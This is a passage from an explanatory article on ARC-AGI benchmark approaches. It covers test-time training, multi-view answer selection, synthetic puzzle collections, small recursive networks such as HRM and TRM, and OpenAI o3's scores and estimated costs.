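| Training on single pairs instead of leave-one-out puzzles | 18 |
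| One adapter for all puzzles together | 22 |
| No training on the outputs of the remaining demonstrations | 26 |

The last difference, of three tasks, could easily be chance. The transformations matter most, since without them the model solves fewer than half as many tasks. When the model trains on single pairs, it practises going from an input to its output with no demonstrations in view, so it has to store the rule in its weights. With leave-one-out puzzles it practises working the rule out from other pairs, as the real test requires, and it solves 11 more tasks.

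For the eight-billion-parameter model, accuracy on all 400 public evaluation tasks rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. That figure combines the weight update with the voting, so it overstates what the update did alone. Cole and Osman separated the two on the private set, using versions of a language model called LongT5:

| LongT5 model | Prior training on ARC-like puzzles | Fixed weights | Fixed weights, with voting | Weight update and voting |
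|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | About a tenth | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Base | Full | 5% | 13% | 39% |
| Large | About a tenth | 10% | 18% | 26% |

For the fully trained model, voting added 8 points, and training on each puzzle at test time added another 26. The 26-point gain is too large to be sampling luck, even on only 100 tasks.

The large model did better than the base model without the update but worse with it. Cole and Osman attribute this to the difference in prior training, and they call heavy practice on ARC puzzles "indispensable" for good results with test-time training. They argue that such practice doesn't merely leak memorised solutions but teaches the model general habits, such as preferring simple rules and checking a guess against every demonstration, so that the brief update can deal with what is particular to the puzzle. The comparison is only weak evidence for their explanation,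 because the models also differ in size and a larger model takes longer to train, which matters under the competition's time limit.

At the end of 2024, Chollet and colleagues wrote that no transductive model with fixed weights had scored above 11%, and took this as a sign that such models cannot generalise to new tasks. The figure seems too low. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports 18% on the private set for a transductive model without test-time training, and Cole and Osman's large model later matched that with voting but no test-time training. Chollet and colleagues may have meant only models that answer without voting, in which case Cole and Osman's best result is 10%. But even 18% is less than half of what Cole and Osman's base model scored with test-time training.

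### Choosing the answer that survives a change of view

A model that outputs a grid directly writes no program to check against the demonstrations. The ARChitects instead tested whether a candidate grid remained probable when the system rotated, reflected or recoloured it together with the rest of the puzzle, as a correct grid should.

Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025, *Product of Experts with LLMs*) started with an eight-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. They cut its vocabulary from more than 120,000 tokens (the units of text a language model processes) to 64, so that every grid cell was a single token. For each puzzle, they trained an adapter for 64 steps on one example at a time, which took 51 seconds on average.

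The model writes a grid one cell at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next cell. A search follows every continuation whose accumulated probability stays above 9% and abandons the rest. The system runs this search on 16 altered versions of the puzzle and pools the grids it finds, about nine per puzzle. It then scores each candidate *s* for puzzle *p* on 16 newly altered versions:

$$\text{score}(s)=\prod_{j=1}^{16}\hat P\big(\phi_j(s)\mid \phi_j(p)\big)$$

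Here φⱼ is one combination of rotation or reflection, colour swap and reordering, and *P̂* is the model's probability for the altered candidate given the altered puzzle. The two candidates with the highest products are submitted as the two attempts.

Multiplying the probabilities penalises a candidate that gets a low probability in even one view. With three views, for example, one candidate might have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, and another 0.4 in each. The first has the higher average, about 0.60 against 0.40, but its product is only 0.008, against 0.064 for the second, so the system picks the second. In the blob puzzle, a model that counts rows would answer with four cells when the test grid is upright and five after a quarter turn, because the turn makes the original columns into rows, whereas a model that counts blobs would answer with five both times.

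Franzen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the product. Let *P* be the true distribution over answers, *P̂*ⱼ the model's distribution in view *j*, and *P̄* the geometric mean of the *m* views, rescaled by a constant *Z* so that it sums to one. With KL as the standard measure of how far an estimated distribution lies from the true one,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\overline P)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P_j)+\log Z,\qquad \log Z\le 0$$

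The combined estimate is therefore at least as good as the individual views are on average, and strictly better whenever they disagree. This result assumes that the transformations leave the correct answer correct. The highest-scoring grid can still be wrong, since every view might make the same mistake.

The method worked well in practice. On the 400 public evaluation tasks, the correct grid was among the candidates for 76.0% of tasks, and the product picked it for 71.6%. Ranking the same candidates by average probability gave 66.6%. The score rose as Franzen and colleagues added each part:

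| Version | Public evaluation score |
|---|---|
| Prior fine-tuning only | 18.3% |
| With the weight update | 44.5% |
| With one answer for each of 16 altered versions | 62.5% |
| With selection by the product | 67.6% |
| With the search for probable grids | 71.6% |

The update added about 26 points, the same as in Cole and Osman's experiment. The later steps together added 27 points without teaching the model anything further. Much of that gain came from giving the model 16 versions of the same puzzle. This wouldn't help a solver that had fully grasped the rule, because it would reach the same answer each time. The adapted model evidently could solve many puzzles in some orientations but not in others.

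### Where the practice puzzles come from

The 400 public training tasks are too few to fine-tune a language model well, so all of these teams made more. The most widely used collection, Michael Hodel's RE-ARC, has a program for each public training task that generates any number of new grids under that task's rule. RE-ARC can therefore supply millions of training examples, but they cover only 400 rules.

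The ARChitects, Franzen and colleagues, trained their model on RE-ARC and no other ARC-like collection because they worried about "conceptual leakage", where a synthetic puzzle happens to contain the idea behind an evaluation task and makes that task much easier than its designer intended. Their 71.6% is therefore better evidence of transfer to unfamiliar rules than the same score would be after training on puzzles from many collections. With the same settings, their system also solved 73.3% of ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles sorted by concept.

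Other teams took more risk. MindsAI generated puzzles by sampling operations from ARC languages, partly modeled on Wind's, and trained its network to name the operations as well as produce the grid. Wind's guesses about what hidden tasks might contain therefore shaped the network's training data. According to Chollet and colleagues, MindsAI also trained on the public evaluation tasks.

Akyürek and colleagues added 6,426 puzzle generators written by GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The generators seem to have helped little, since a model trained without their puzzles did better after test-time training than one trained with them. The researchers could find no simple rule behind some of the generated puzzles.

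Li and colleagues made the largest collection, and theirs did help. They wrote Python programs for 100 public training tasks, and later raised the number to 160. Each program, called a seed, contains an English description of the puzzle, a function that solves it and a function that generates new input grids. A language model combined and altered the descriptions to invent new puzzles, then wrote code for each one, using similar seeds as examples. Running the code produced the grids. This produced 200,000 puzzles, and material from earlier experiments and RE-ARC brought the total to 400,000.

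Li and colleagues trained on 400,000 puzzles generated from 160 seeds, which seems contrary to the spirit of a test about learning from few examples. They argue that the seeds are their real training data, and that the rest is computation that turns the seeds into a usable network. Adding more seeds soon stopped helping, while generating more puzzles from the same seeds continued to help. They conjecture that 100 or so tasks already introduce essentially all the important concepts.

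But the language model that remixes the seeds contributes knowledge too. Li and colleagues trained a model to write programs, and its accuracy was 11.07% when GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and 18.78% when the stronger GPT-4 wrote them, with the same number of synthetic puzzles.

### Two models with the same practice

Li and colleagues compared induction with transduction by training two copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the same set of their synthetic puzzles. One learned to write a Python function that explains the demonstrations, and the other learned to output the test grid directly.

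With 100,000 puzzles from the cheaper generator, the inductive model solved 11.07% of the public evaluation tasks and the transductive model 13.50%. Together they solved 19.50%, with the transductive model used only when the inductive model found no program that fitted the demonstrations. The sets of tasks they solved can therefore have overlapped by at most about 5% of the evaluation tasks, less than half of either model's total. Chance differences between training runs could produce such a small overlap, so Li and colleagues trained many copies of each model from different random starting points. Copies of one model tended to solve the same tasks as each other, but not the same tasks as copies of the other model.

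The inductive model did better at counting, exact calculation and puzzles that combine several ideas, while the transductive model did better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. The inductive model should therefore do better on the blob puzzle.

This result complicates the view that ARC scores depend on coverage, meaning how many of the hidden concepts a model has met in practice. Both models had the same practice set, so a concept missing from it cannot explain why one solves a puzzle and the other does not. What the models carried over to new puzzles also depended on the form in which they had to express it.

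Test-time training narrows the difference between the two models. Li and colleagues' transductive model alone solved 42.2% of the tasks that the inductive model could solve. It solved 73.5% of them with Akyürek and colleagues' version of test-time training. Its earlier training was the same in both cases, so the additional solutions must come from the per-task training and the voting.

Li and colleagues reached 56.75% on the public evaluation tasks by combining their inductive and transductive models with the larger data set and their own test-time training. Akyürek and colleagues applied their procedure to the transductive model, left the inductive model unchanged, and reached 62.8% (the text of their paper gives 61.9%). This is the joint system that scored 47.5% on the semi-private set.

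### The drop from public to hidden tasks

The system's score fell by about a quarter, from 62.8% on the public tasks to 47.5% on the semi-private tasks, which its makers had never seen. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the semi-private tasks may differ more from the training data. But failed transfer may not be the only cause of the fall, because the public tasks are easier and the team tuned its settings on 80 of them. They also acknowledge that Llama's original training data may have included the public set.

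Other systems took the same kinds of test and help to separate these causes:

| System | Developers trained the model on ARC-like puzzles | Public evaluation | Hidden set | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues, with Li and colleagues' models | Yes | 62.8% | 47.5% (semi-private) | 76% |
| The ARChitects | Yes | 71.6% | 53.5% (private) | 75% |
| Li and colleagues, reduced version without test-time training | Yes | 36.5% | 19% (private) | 52% |
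| Berman, 2024 | No | 58.5% | 53.6% (semi-private) | 92% |
| Greenblatt | No | 42% | 43% (semi-private) | 102% |

The three systems with specialised practice lost between 15 and 18 points, while Berman's and Greenblatt's systems lost little or nothing. Difficulty alone should have affected all of these systems. The difference suggests that practice on ARC-like puzzles helped more with the public tasks than with the hidden ones, perhaps because developers use the public tasks to decide which practice data and settings to keep.

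However, the evidence is not strong. Akyürek and colleagues' drop is about 10 points larger than Berman's, but the standard error of that difference could be as large as 8 points. Berman and Greenblatt also used program-writing models, which may respond differently to harder puzzles. The ARChitects' two scores are not from identical runs, because the competition limited them to 12 hours on one older processor. Lost transfer probably accounts for between none and two-thirds of the 15-point drop, with the rest due to difficulty and chance.

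Li and colleagues' reduced version, which had no test-time training, kept the smallest share of its score. This fits the idea that adapting to each puzzle makes up for weak transfer from practice. But the reduced version also tried far fewer programs, and with only 19 hidden tasks solved, the difference may be noise.

### NVARC in 2025

The same approach won the next competition, on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, two NVIDIA researchers who entered as NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private set. NVARC released its code with 103,000 synthetic puzzles and 3.2 million augmented ones. The team's main model is a four-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, half the size of the ARChitects' 2024 model. ARC Prize describes the entry as combining an improved version of the ARChitects' test-time training with the Tiny Recursive Model, a very small network that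 learns from ARC puzzles alone.

The ARChitects came second in the 2025 competition with 16.53%. They had replaced their cell-by-cell model with one that fills in masked cells across the whole grid and repeatedly revises its answer, but they still chose answers by comparing several views of each puzzle. MindsAI came third with 12.64%, using test-time training, voting among answers to altered versions of each puzzle, and some new pretraining techniques, according to Chollet and colleagues' account of the competition.

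NVARC's lead over the ARChitects may not come from its synthetic puzzles, because the two also used different base models and only NVARC added the small recursive networks. The gap of 7.5 points is about nine of the 120 private tasks, or roughly one and a half standard errors. The final score measures the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the synthetic puzzles, the base model and the per-task training each contributed.

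### Adaptation to a rule or practice on similar puzzles?

The 2024 results allow a better estimate. Akyürek and colleagues applied the same test-time procedure to two models of similar size, their own and Li and colleagues' transductive model, which had practised on the larger collection of synthetic puzzles. Li and colleagues had already measured their model without the procedure, so the public evaluation scores form a small table:

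| Prior practice | Fixed weights | Weight update and voting |
|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues' puzzles | 18.3% | 47.1% |
| Li and colleagues' 400,000 puzzles | 29.1% | 53.0% |

In the table, training on each puzzle at test time adds 24 to 29 points. The wider practice adds 11 points without test-time training, but only 6 with it. The comparison is imperfect because the base models were slightly different versions of Llama.

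Both of these models had already been trained on many ARC-like puzzles, so the table doesn't show what the update would do for a model without that training. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, tested this with two much smaller networks. Their best public evaluation score for VARC was 35.5% with per-task training alone and 40.0% when the network had also been trained earlier on the ARC training tasks. For the Tiny Recursive Model, the figures were 19.6% and 37.5%. How much earlier training helps therefore depends heavily on the network, and Cole and Osman's claim that it is indispensable holds more for reaching the highest scores than for making per-task training work at all.

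Most of the gain over a fixed model seems to have come from the puzzle's own demonstrations, at least on ARC-AGI-1. The experiments that isolate the weight update kept the model and its practice on similar puzzles the same, and the score still rose by about 26 points. That practice probably determined the score before the update and, in larger language models, how much the update could raise it.

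A model can adapt to a puzzle without learning a new rule. Cole and Osman point out that a model may already have identified the right transformation and still get a cell or two wrong, and that training on the puzzle can correct those errors. The training may also make the model better at handling ARC grids in general.

Akyürek and colleagues trained one shared adapter on the demonstrations of all the puzzles together. It should have picked up any general skill at least as well as a separate adapter for each puzzle, but it solved 22 tasks instead of 29. At least those seven tasks seem to depend on keeping one puzzle's rule apart from the others. The shared adapter still solved 17 more tasks than the fixed model, but the reason is unclear because it had also seen the demonstrations of every puzzle it answered. A cleaner test would train the adapter on one puzzle's demonstrations and test it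 on another puzzle. Any improvement that remained would be general skill, and the part that disappeared would be what the model had learned about the first puzzle's rule.

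## What do small networks with no prior training show?

The language models that did well on ARC in 2024 had already learned an unknown amount from the internet. Training a network from random weights on ARC puzzles alone removes most of this uncertainty, because its correct answers must come from the puzzles or from what its designers built in. Several such networks appeared in 2025 and 2026, and some score above 40% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1.

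CompressARC trains a new network for each puzzle. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model each train one network on nearly a thousand puzzles together. Chollet and colleagues' 2025 competition report describes all three as fitting a network to a specific task with only that task's examples, but this is true only of CompressARC.

### One network per puzzle

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, gave CompressARC 76,000 parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as the ARChitects' language model of 2024. They based it on the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description of it. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023), which presents an earlier solver based on the same principle, writes the length as

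$$L(M,D)=L(M)+L(D\mid M)$$

where *M* is the model, *D* is the data, and *L*(*D* | *M*) is the length of whatever the model leaves unexplained. A model that is too simple leaves many errors to list, and a model that memorises every grid is itself long.

Liao and Gu imagine the shortest program that prints a whole puzzle, with anything at all in place of the missing test output. If the program is really short, it should produce all the outputs by one rule, and the same rule should then fill the gap correctly. Nobody can search all programs for the shortest, so CompressARC approximates the search by training a network:

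1. The system creates a network with random weights for the puzzle.
2. It feeds the network an array of random numbers, *z*, drawn from a normal distribution with an adjustable mean μ and spread Σ. The network turns *z* into a probability for each colour in each cell of every grid, including the missing one.
3. It computes the loss

$$L=\mathrm{KL}\big(N(\mu,\Sigma)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big)+\text{cross-entropy on the known grids}$$

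4. It adjusts μ, Σ and the weights to reduce the loss, and repeats this 2,000 times, which takes about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card.
5. It submits the two test outputs that the network produced most often along the way, giving less weight to early and uncertain ones.

The first term of the loss measures how much information *z* carries about the puzzle. The second measures how much extra information it would take to correct the network's errors on the grids it is given, including the test input. The loss doesn't include the missing output, so training influences the network's answer only by favouring short descriptions of the other grids.

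In one puzzle, lines divide the grid into boxes, and the colour of each outer box depends on which side of the grid it is on. Storing one table that matches colours to sides takes less information than storing the colour of every box in every demonstration. After 350 steps, the network was putting the right colours in the side boxes of the test grid. When Liao and Gu examined *z* at the end, it contained the positions of the dividing lines and a table of colours by direction. This is unusually direct evidence that a network extracted a rule from a few examples, though Liao and Gu admit that the run was lucky. In some repeats, a necessary part of *z* lost its information early, and the network typically did not recover the correct answer.

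The compression argument is incomplete because the loss does not count the network's weights, an omission Liao and Gu call "somewhat reckless". Four pairs of the largest possible grids contain 8 × 900 cells, which take about 24,000 bits to write out in full. The network's 76,000 weights would take 76,000 bits even at one bit each, so counting them would make the network longer than the puzzle. The compression principle motivated the system's design but doesn't by itself explain why the system works.

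CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the easier training puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Each network is trained on only one puzzle, so the program can't transfer anything between tasks, and its score is an unusually clean measure of generalisation within a task.

### What the designers supplied

Liao and Gu themselves used the puzzles in the public training set to improve the design of the network's layers, and they describe the architecture as heavily engineered. As with Wind's program in 2020, people applied ideas from the known puzzles to the hidden ones.

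The network has several built-in symmetries. By default, it treats two versions of a puzzle as equivalent if they differ only in the order of the demonstrations, in the colours other than black, or by a rotation or reflection. To treat red differently from blue, it needs extra information in *z*. Some layers shift a pattern by one cell, or carry a value across the grid in one of eight directions. The network also has separate storage for facts about colours, rows, columns, directions and their combinations, so its design already included a place for the box puzzle's table of colours by direction.

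A few rules operate outside the network. If every demonstration output is the same size as its input, the system makes the answer the same size as the test input. If all the demonstration outputs share one size, it uses that size. It also never uses a colour that is absent from the puzzle. Symmetry and direction belong to the core knowledge that ARC allows every solver, but the colour rule reflects a habit of the puzzle writers that Liao and Gu noticed in the data.

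The system's abilities closely match this design. It can fill in missing patches, crop, connect dots with lines and recognise adjacent cells, and Liao and Gu believe that each of these abilities comes from particular layers. It can't count or detect whether cells are connected, so it would presumably fail the blob-counting puzzle, which requires both. Although it treats a rotated puzzle as the same puzzle, it can't carry out a rule that rotates or reflects a shape within one.

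For comparison, Liao and Gu trained a U-Net, a standard image-processing network, on the demonstrations of one puzzle at a time. It solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. They also list a brute-force search through rules, which uses no training data and scored 40% on the private set. A system can evidently contain a great deal of knowledge about ARC without being trained on any data.

### Rules stored under an identifier

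*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a brain-inspired model, HRM, with 27 million parameters in two main modules. A fast module works on details and updates several times for each update of a slow module, which is meant to do the planning. An outer loop feeds the model's internal state back into it for another round, up to 16 times. During training, the model compares its draft with the correct output and updates its weights after every round. It also learns when to stop.

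Wang and colleagues reported that their model scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 after training on about 1,000 examples, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. The examples were 960 puzzles: the 400 public training tasks, 160 from ConceptARC, and the demonstration pairs of the 400 public evaluation tasks used to score the model. The team rotated, recoloured and otherwise altered each puzzle up to 1,000 times, producing nearly a million versions.

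The evaluation demonstrations have to be in the training data because HRM's input at test time doesn't include them. The input is one grid and an identifier for the puzzle and the way the system has altered it, so a rotated copy of a puzzle has its own identifier. Each identifier selects a learned list of numbers, called an embedding. In the blob-counting puzzle, all three demonstrations would have the same identifier, and training would adjust the embedding and the shared weights until each input led to the right strip. The model would then receive the test grid with that identifier.

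Training on these demonstration pairs is legitimate, since every ARC solver may use them and HRM never trains on the test outputs. But it makes the score hard to interpret, because the model may have learned each rule mainly from that puzzle's own demonstrations, or it may have learned most of what it needed from practice on hundreds of other puzzles.

### ARC Prize takes the model apart

In August 2025, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported an independent check of the claim. On the semi-private sets, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize puts its public score on ARC-AGI-1 at 41%, which is nine points higher, or about 1.7 standard errors. The model had clearly done more than fit the public puzzles.

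ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time:

| Change | Effect on the public evaluation score |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| One round of refinement instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes through the outer loop instead of one | About twice as high |
| Training on the 400 evaluation tasks' demonstrations only | 31% instead of 41% |
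| 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |

The two-speed design that gave HRM its name contributed little, and the model's small advantage over the transformer may come from its extra computing. The outer loop mattered much more, mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes through the loop but limited to one when answering scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with only one pass. More passes when answering added less. The loop seems to help largely by improving training, rather than by letting the model rethink each puzzle.

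ARC Prize slightly overstates the case when it concludes from the 31% that transfer between tasks has limited benefits and that HRM mostly stores solutions to the particular puzzles in the evaluation. Removing the other 560 puzzles lowered the score by a quarter, a drop of about three standard errors. The 31% also still includes some transfer, because one network trained on all 400 evaluation puzzles together.

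Training a separate HRM on each puzzle would be the decisive experiment. ARC Prize did not have time to run it but guessed that the result would be close to CompressARC's, which it gives as 21%. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck's test of the Tiny Recursive Model, HRM's successor, fits that guess well. The network solved about 20% of the tasks with per-task training alone and nearly twice as many when it had first been trained on other puzzles, so roughly half of the score of such networks may depend on that earlier training.

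### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network of seven million parameters. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) stores the input grid *x*, a current answer *y*, and a scratch state *z*. It updates *z* six times using all three, then updates *y* using *y* and *z*. It runs this sequence three times per round, for up to 16 rounds, so a single answer can take 336 passes through the same two layers.

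TRM scored 44.6% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on that of ARC-AGI-2, and the paper won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards. A plain network of 27 million parameters that predicts the output directly, without these loops, scored 21.0% and 0%. Jolicoeur-Martineau measured the contribution of TRM's individual parts only on Sudoku, however, and the results may not hold for ARC. The version that did best on Sudoku, with 87.4%, scored only 29.6% on ARC-AGI-1. (She trained a separate network for each kind of puzzle, so none of these results involve transfer between domains.)

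The figure of seven million parameters also leaves out the identifiers. Each altered copy of each puzzle has its own identifier, an embedding of 512 learned numbers. With 960 puzzles and 1,000 copies of each, the embeddings would contain about 490 million numbers, 70 times as many as the network itself, though only a small part of them applies to any one puzzle.

Later in 2025, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested the trained copy of TRM that ARC Prize had used to verify its results. They ran it on the 400 public evaluation tasks:

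| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct identifiers, vote over 1,000 altered copies | 40.00% |
| Correct identifiers, one unaltered copy, no vote | 29.25% |
| One blank identifier for every puzzle, with the vote | 0% |
| Random wrong identifiers, with the vote | 0% |

Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the identifier works as a key to a stored program, which the small network then runs, but they acknowledge that they did not look inside the network to confirm this. Without the right identifier, TRM has only an input grid and no information about the rule. A person in that position would fail too, so the two scores of zero are less damaging than they may seem. They confirm where the model stores what it has learned about a puzzle, but not whether it learned a general rule or something closer to a memorised response. The correct answers on unseen test grids are better evidence of which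 it learned.

Results from the same tests match ARC Prize's finding about the loops. With voting, the answer after the first recursion step was right for 38.25% of tasks, and further steps raised this only to 40.5%. More training can still help. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2 for a revised version trained on the same data. It also cites 53.8% and 16.0% for a related model, URM, which has twice as many blocks of layers and trains for twice as many passes through the data.

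### Taking on a new puzzle

A language model can attempt a new puzzle as soon as the demonstrations are in its prompt, but HRM and TRM have no embedding for a new puzzle. Someone has to assign the puzzle identifiers and train the network on its demonstrations before the model can give a useful answer.

Retraining from random weights takes a lot of computation. Jolicoeur-Martineau's ARC runs took about three days on four data-centre processors. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), this is about 750,000 training steps, whereas the 2025 competition's limits allowed about 15,000 steps with batches half the size, or one hundredth as many examples. The paper's solution is to train TRM on public ARC tasks in advance and only fine-tune it on the new ones. This is again test-time training of a pretrained model, although the pretraining uses only ARC tasks. CompressARC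 avoids the problem by training from scratch on each puzzle in 20 minutes, but it carries nothing it learns from one puzzle to the next.

Wang and colleagues told ARC Prize that earlier versions of HRM took the demonstrations as input. This worked well on larger collections of ARC-like puzzles, but identifiers worked much better on the small official set. A likely reason is that a network needs many puzzles to learn how to infer a rule from examples in its input. With fewer than a thousand puzzles, it may be easier to train each rule into the network separately.

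Self-reported scores from *arc tiny transformer models*, a set of published models, give some idea of how much test-time training and choosing among candidates can help together. A transformer with 50 million parameters, trained from scratch, solved 9.0% of the public evaluation tasks when it gave one answer to each without adapting. With test-time training and a choice among 128 candidates, the same model solved 47.75%.

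### Image networks and the transformers of 2026

CompressARC's layers were made for ARC, but networks designed for photographs have some of the same assumptions built in. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) treats each puzzle as a translation from one image to another. Its system, VARC, enlarges a grid by a random factor, places it at a random position on a larger canvas, and uses an image network to choose the colour of every output pixel. Such networks group nearby pixels and process a shape the same way wherever it appears in the image.

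This seems to suit ARC very well, since in Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck's tests VARC solved over a third of the public evaluation tasks with per-task training alone. Liao and Gu's U-Net, also an image network trained on one puzzle at a time, solved less than 1%. The two experiments differ in several ways, but the canvas and the random changes of size and position probably account for much of the gap.

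The small transformers of 2026 produce grids one cell at a time, as language models do. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports training one from scratch in an hour and a half on a single consumer graphics card. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a larger one that took just over four hours to train and answer the puzzles on a data-centre processor. Each system's developers reported the scores below, which are all for public evaluation sets.

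| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million, without embeddings | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Vakde's transformer | Not stated here | 44% | 7% |
| Cognizant's transformer | 75 million | About 76% | About 17% |
| Eight of Cognizant's transformers together | 600 million | About 80% | About 22% |

Cognizant's model trains only on ARC-related data, including the demonstrations of the public evaluation tasks. The input labels each cell with its row, column and grid, so the model doesn't have to infer the layout from a string of symbols. It learns to predict four cells ahead instead of one, which raised the score from about 70% to 76%. Simple checks then discard candidate answers that break a relationship common to all the demonstrations, such as a fixed ratio between input and output sizes. The system ranks the rest by their probability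 across several altered views of the task, much as the ARChitects did.

This model answers from one demonstration pair and the test input. One pair is not enough to determine the rule in the blob-counting puzzle. Apart from the final checks, the other two demonstrations can affect the answer only through training. Cognizant's system therefore still relies on training on the puzzles it will be tested on, although it does not need HRM's identifiers.

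The 76% should be treated with some caution until someone tests the system on hidden tasks, because earlier systems that had practised on ARC-like puzzles, including HRM, scored lower on hidden tasks.

Explanations of these scores can also be unreliable. Vakde's *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* credited an earlier model's low cost largely to training it to predict the input grids as well as the outputs, but warned that the idea needed more tests. Vakde's later model dropped this approach, and *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in just 70 cents* attributes the model's higher score mainly to more varied data, eight layers instead of four, and newer components.

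### Little data, many assumptions

These networks can learn some ARC rules from a handful of examples without any knowledge from the internet. CompressARC solved a fifth of the public evaluation puzzles and VARC about a third, each with no training on other puzzles. A language model's score in the thirties on the same set is therefore not evidence that it needed its outside knowledge, unless it solves different puzzles from the ones these networks solve.

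The networks receive almost no data about each rule, but they do receive information about ARC as a whole. Liao and Gu built in the assumption that colour and orientation make no difference, and the developers of the other systems taught it through altered copies of the puzzles. HRM came close to its best score with thirty copies per puzzle, so the networks apparently need to learn only a few such regularities, which people had already identified.

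The importance of joint training varies more. Practice on other puzzles supplied about a tenth of VARC's score in Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck's tests, at least a quarter of HRM's, and nearly half of TRM's. VARC gained least, and it has the most suitable built-in assumptions about images. Only three systems are compared, but the pattern suggests that built-in assumptions and practice can partly substitute for each other. If so, a network that needs little practice may need little more because of the assumptions its designers built in than because it learns efficiently.

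Liao and Gu's list of abilities can be used to test this. If particular layers confer particular abilities, removing the layer that carries values across the grid should make CompressARC fail puzzles about drawing lines but leave most others unaffected. Adding a layer for counting should likewise let it solve counting puzzles but few other new ones. The more closely the solved puzzles matched the list of layers, the more CompressARC would resemble the hand-written languages of 2020, with gradient descent in place of search.

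## What did OpenAI's o3 show in December 2024?

General-purpose language models, trained on enormous amounts of text, did badly on ARC when they had to answer the puzzles directly. In 2024 ARC Prize gave several commercial models the same plain prompt and one attempt at each task. Chollet and colleagues report that on the semi-private set, Google's Gemini 1.5 scored 4.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 5% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 18%. A reasoning model is a language model that learns in training to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer.

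OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger reasoning model, on 20 December 2024. ARC Prize had tested it beforehand and published the results the same day in Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize ran o3 with either 6 or 1,024 samples per task, as OpenAI had directed. Mitchell (2024), in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, understands a sample as an independent run on the same prompt, with the most frequent answer chosen as the final one.

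| Task set | Samples per task | Score | Tokens in total | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 56,000 |
| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 56,000 |
| Public evaluation, 400 tasks | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | 46,000 |
| Public evaluation, 400 tasks | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | 23,000 |

(The last column is the total divided by the number of tasks and samples. ARC Prize doesn't explain why the figure for the last run is so low.)

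With six samples, o3 beat Berman's 53.6%, the best earlier result on the semi-private set, by 22 points. That gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. o3's lead over the earlier methods combined was smaller. ARC Prize noted that a large ensemble of entries from the 2024 competition could score 81% on the private set. But o3 was a single system with a very simple prompt and no hand-written operations or Python interpreter.

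o3 also scored almost as well on hidden tasks as on public ones. Its hidden-task score was 91% of its public score with six samples and 96% with 1,024. The ratio was similar for Berman's system, but about three quarters for those of the ARChitects and Akyürek's team. The drop would probably have been larger if o3 had memorised many of the public evaluation tasks, which are all on the web.

In the two semi-private runs the samples were equally long, so the extra computing went into more attempts at each puzzle, not longer reasoning. If Mitchell is right about the voting, more attempts help when o3 produces the correct grid more often than any other. Suppose that o3 produces the correct grid in 30% of its attempts at some puzzle and that its wrong grids are all different. In six attempts the correct grid appears at least twice, and so wins the vote, about 58% of the time. In 1,024 attempts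 it appears about 300 times and wins practically always. The puzzles that o3 still missed with 1,024 samples are therefore probably ones where it produced a particular wrong grid more often than the correct one, and further samples would not have helped much.

### The cost estimates

OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize estimated the cost of the o3 runs from other models' prices. Its estimates for the same runs have since risen about tenfold, then fallen most of the way back.

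| Estimate | Price per million tokens | 6 samples, per task | 1,024 samples, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About $60 | $20 | $3,460 |
| March 2025, at the price of OpenAI's o1-pro | About $600 | About $200 | About $34,000 |
| December 2025, at the price of OpenAI's o3-pro | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

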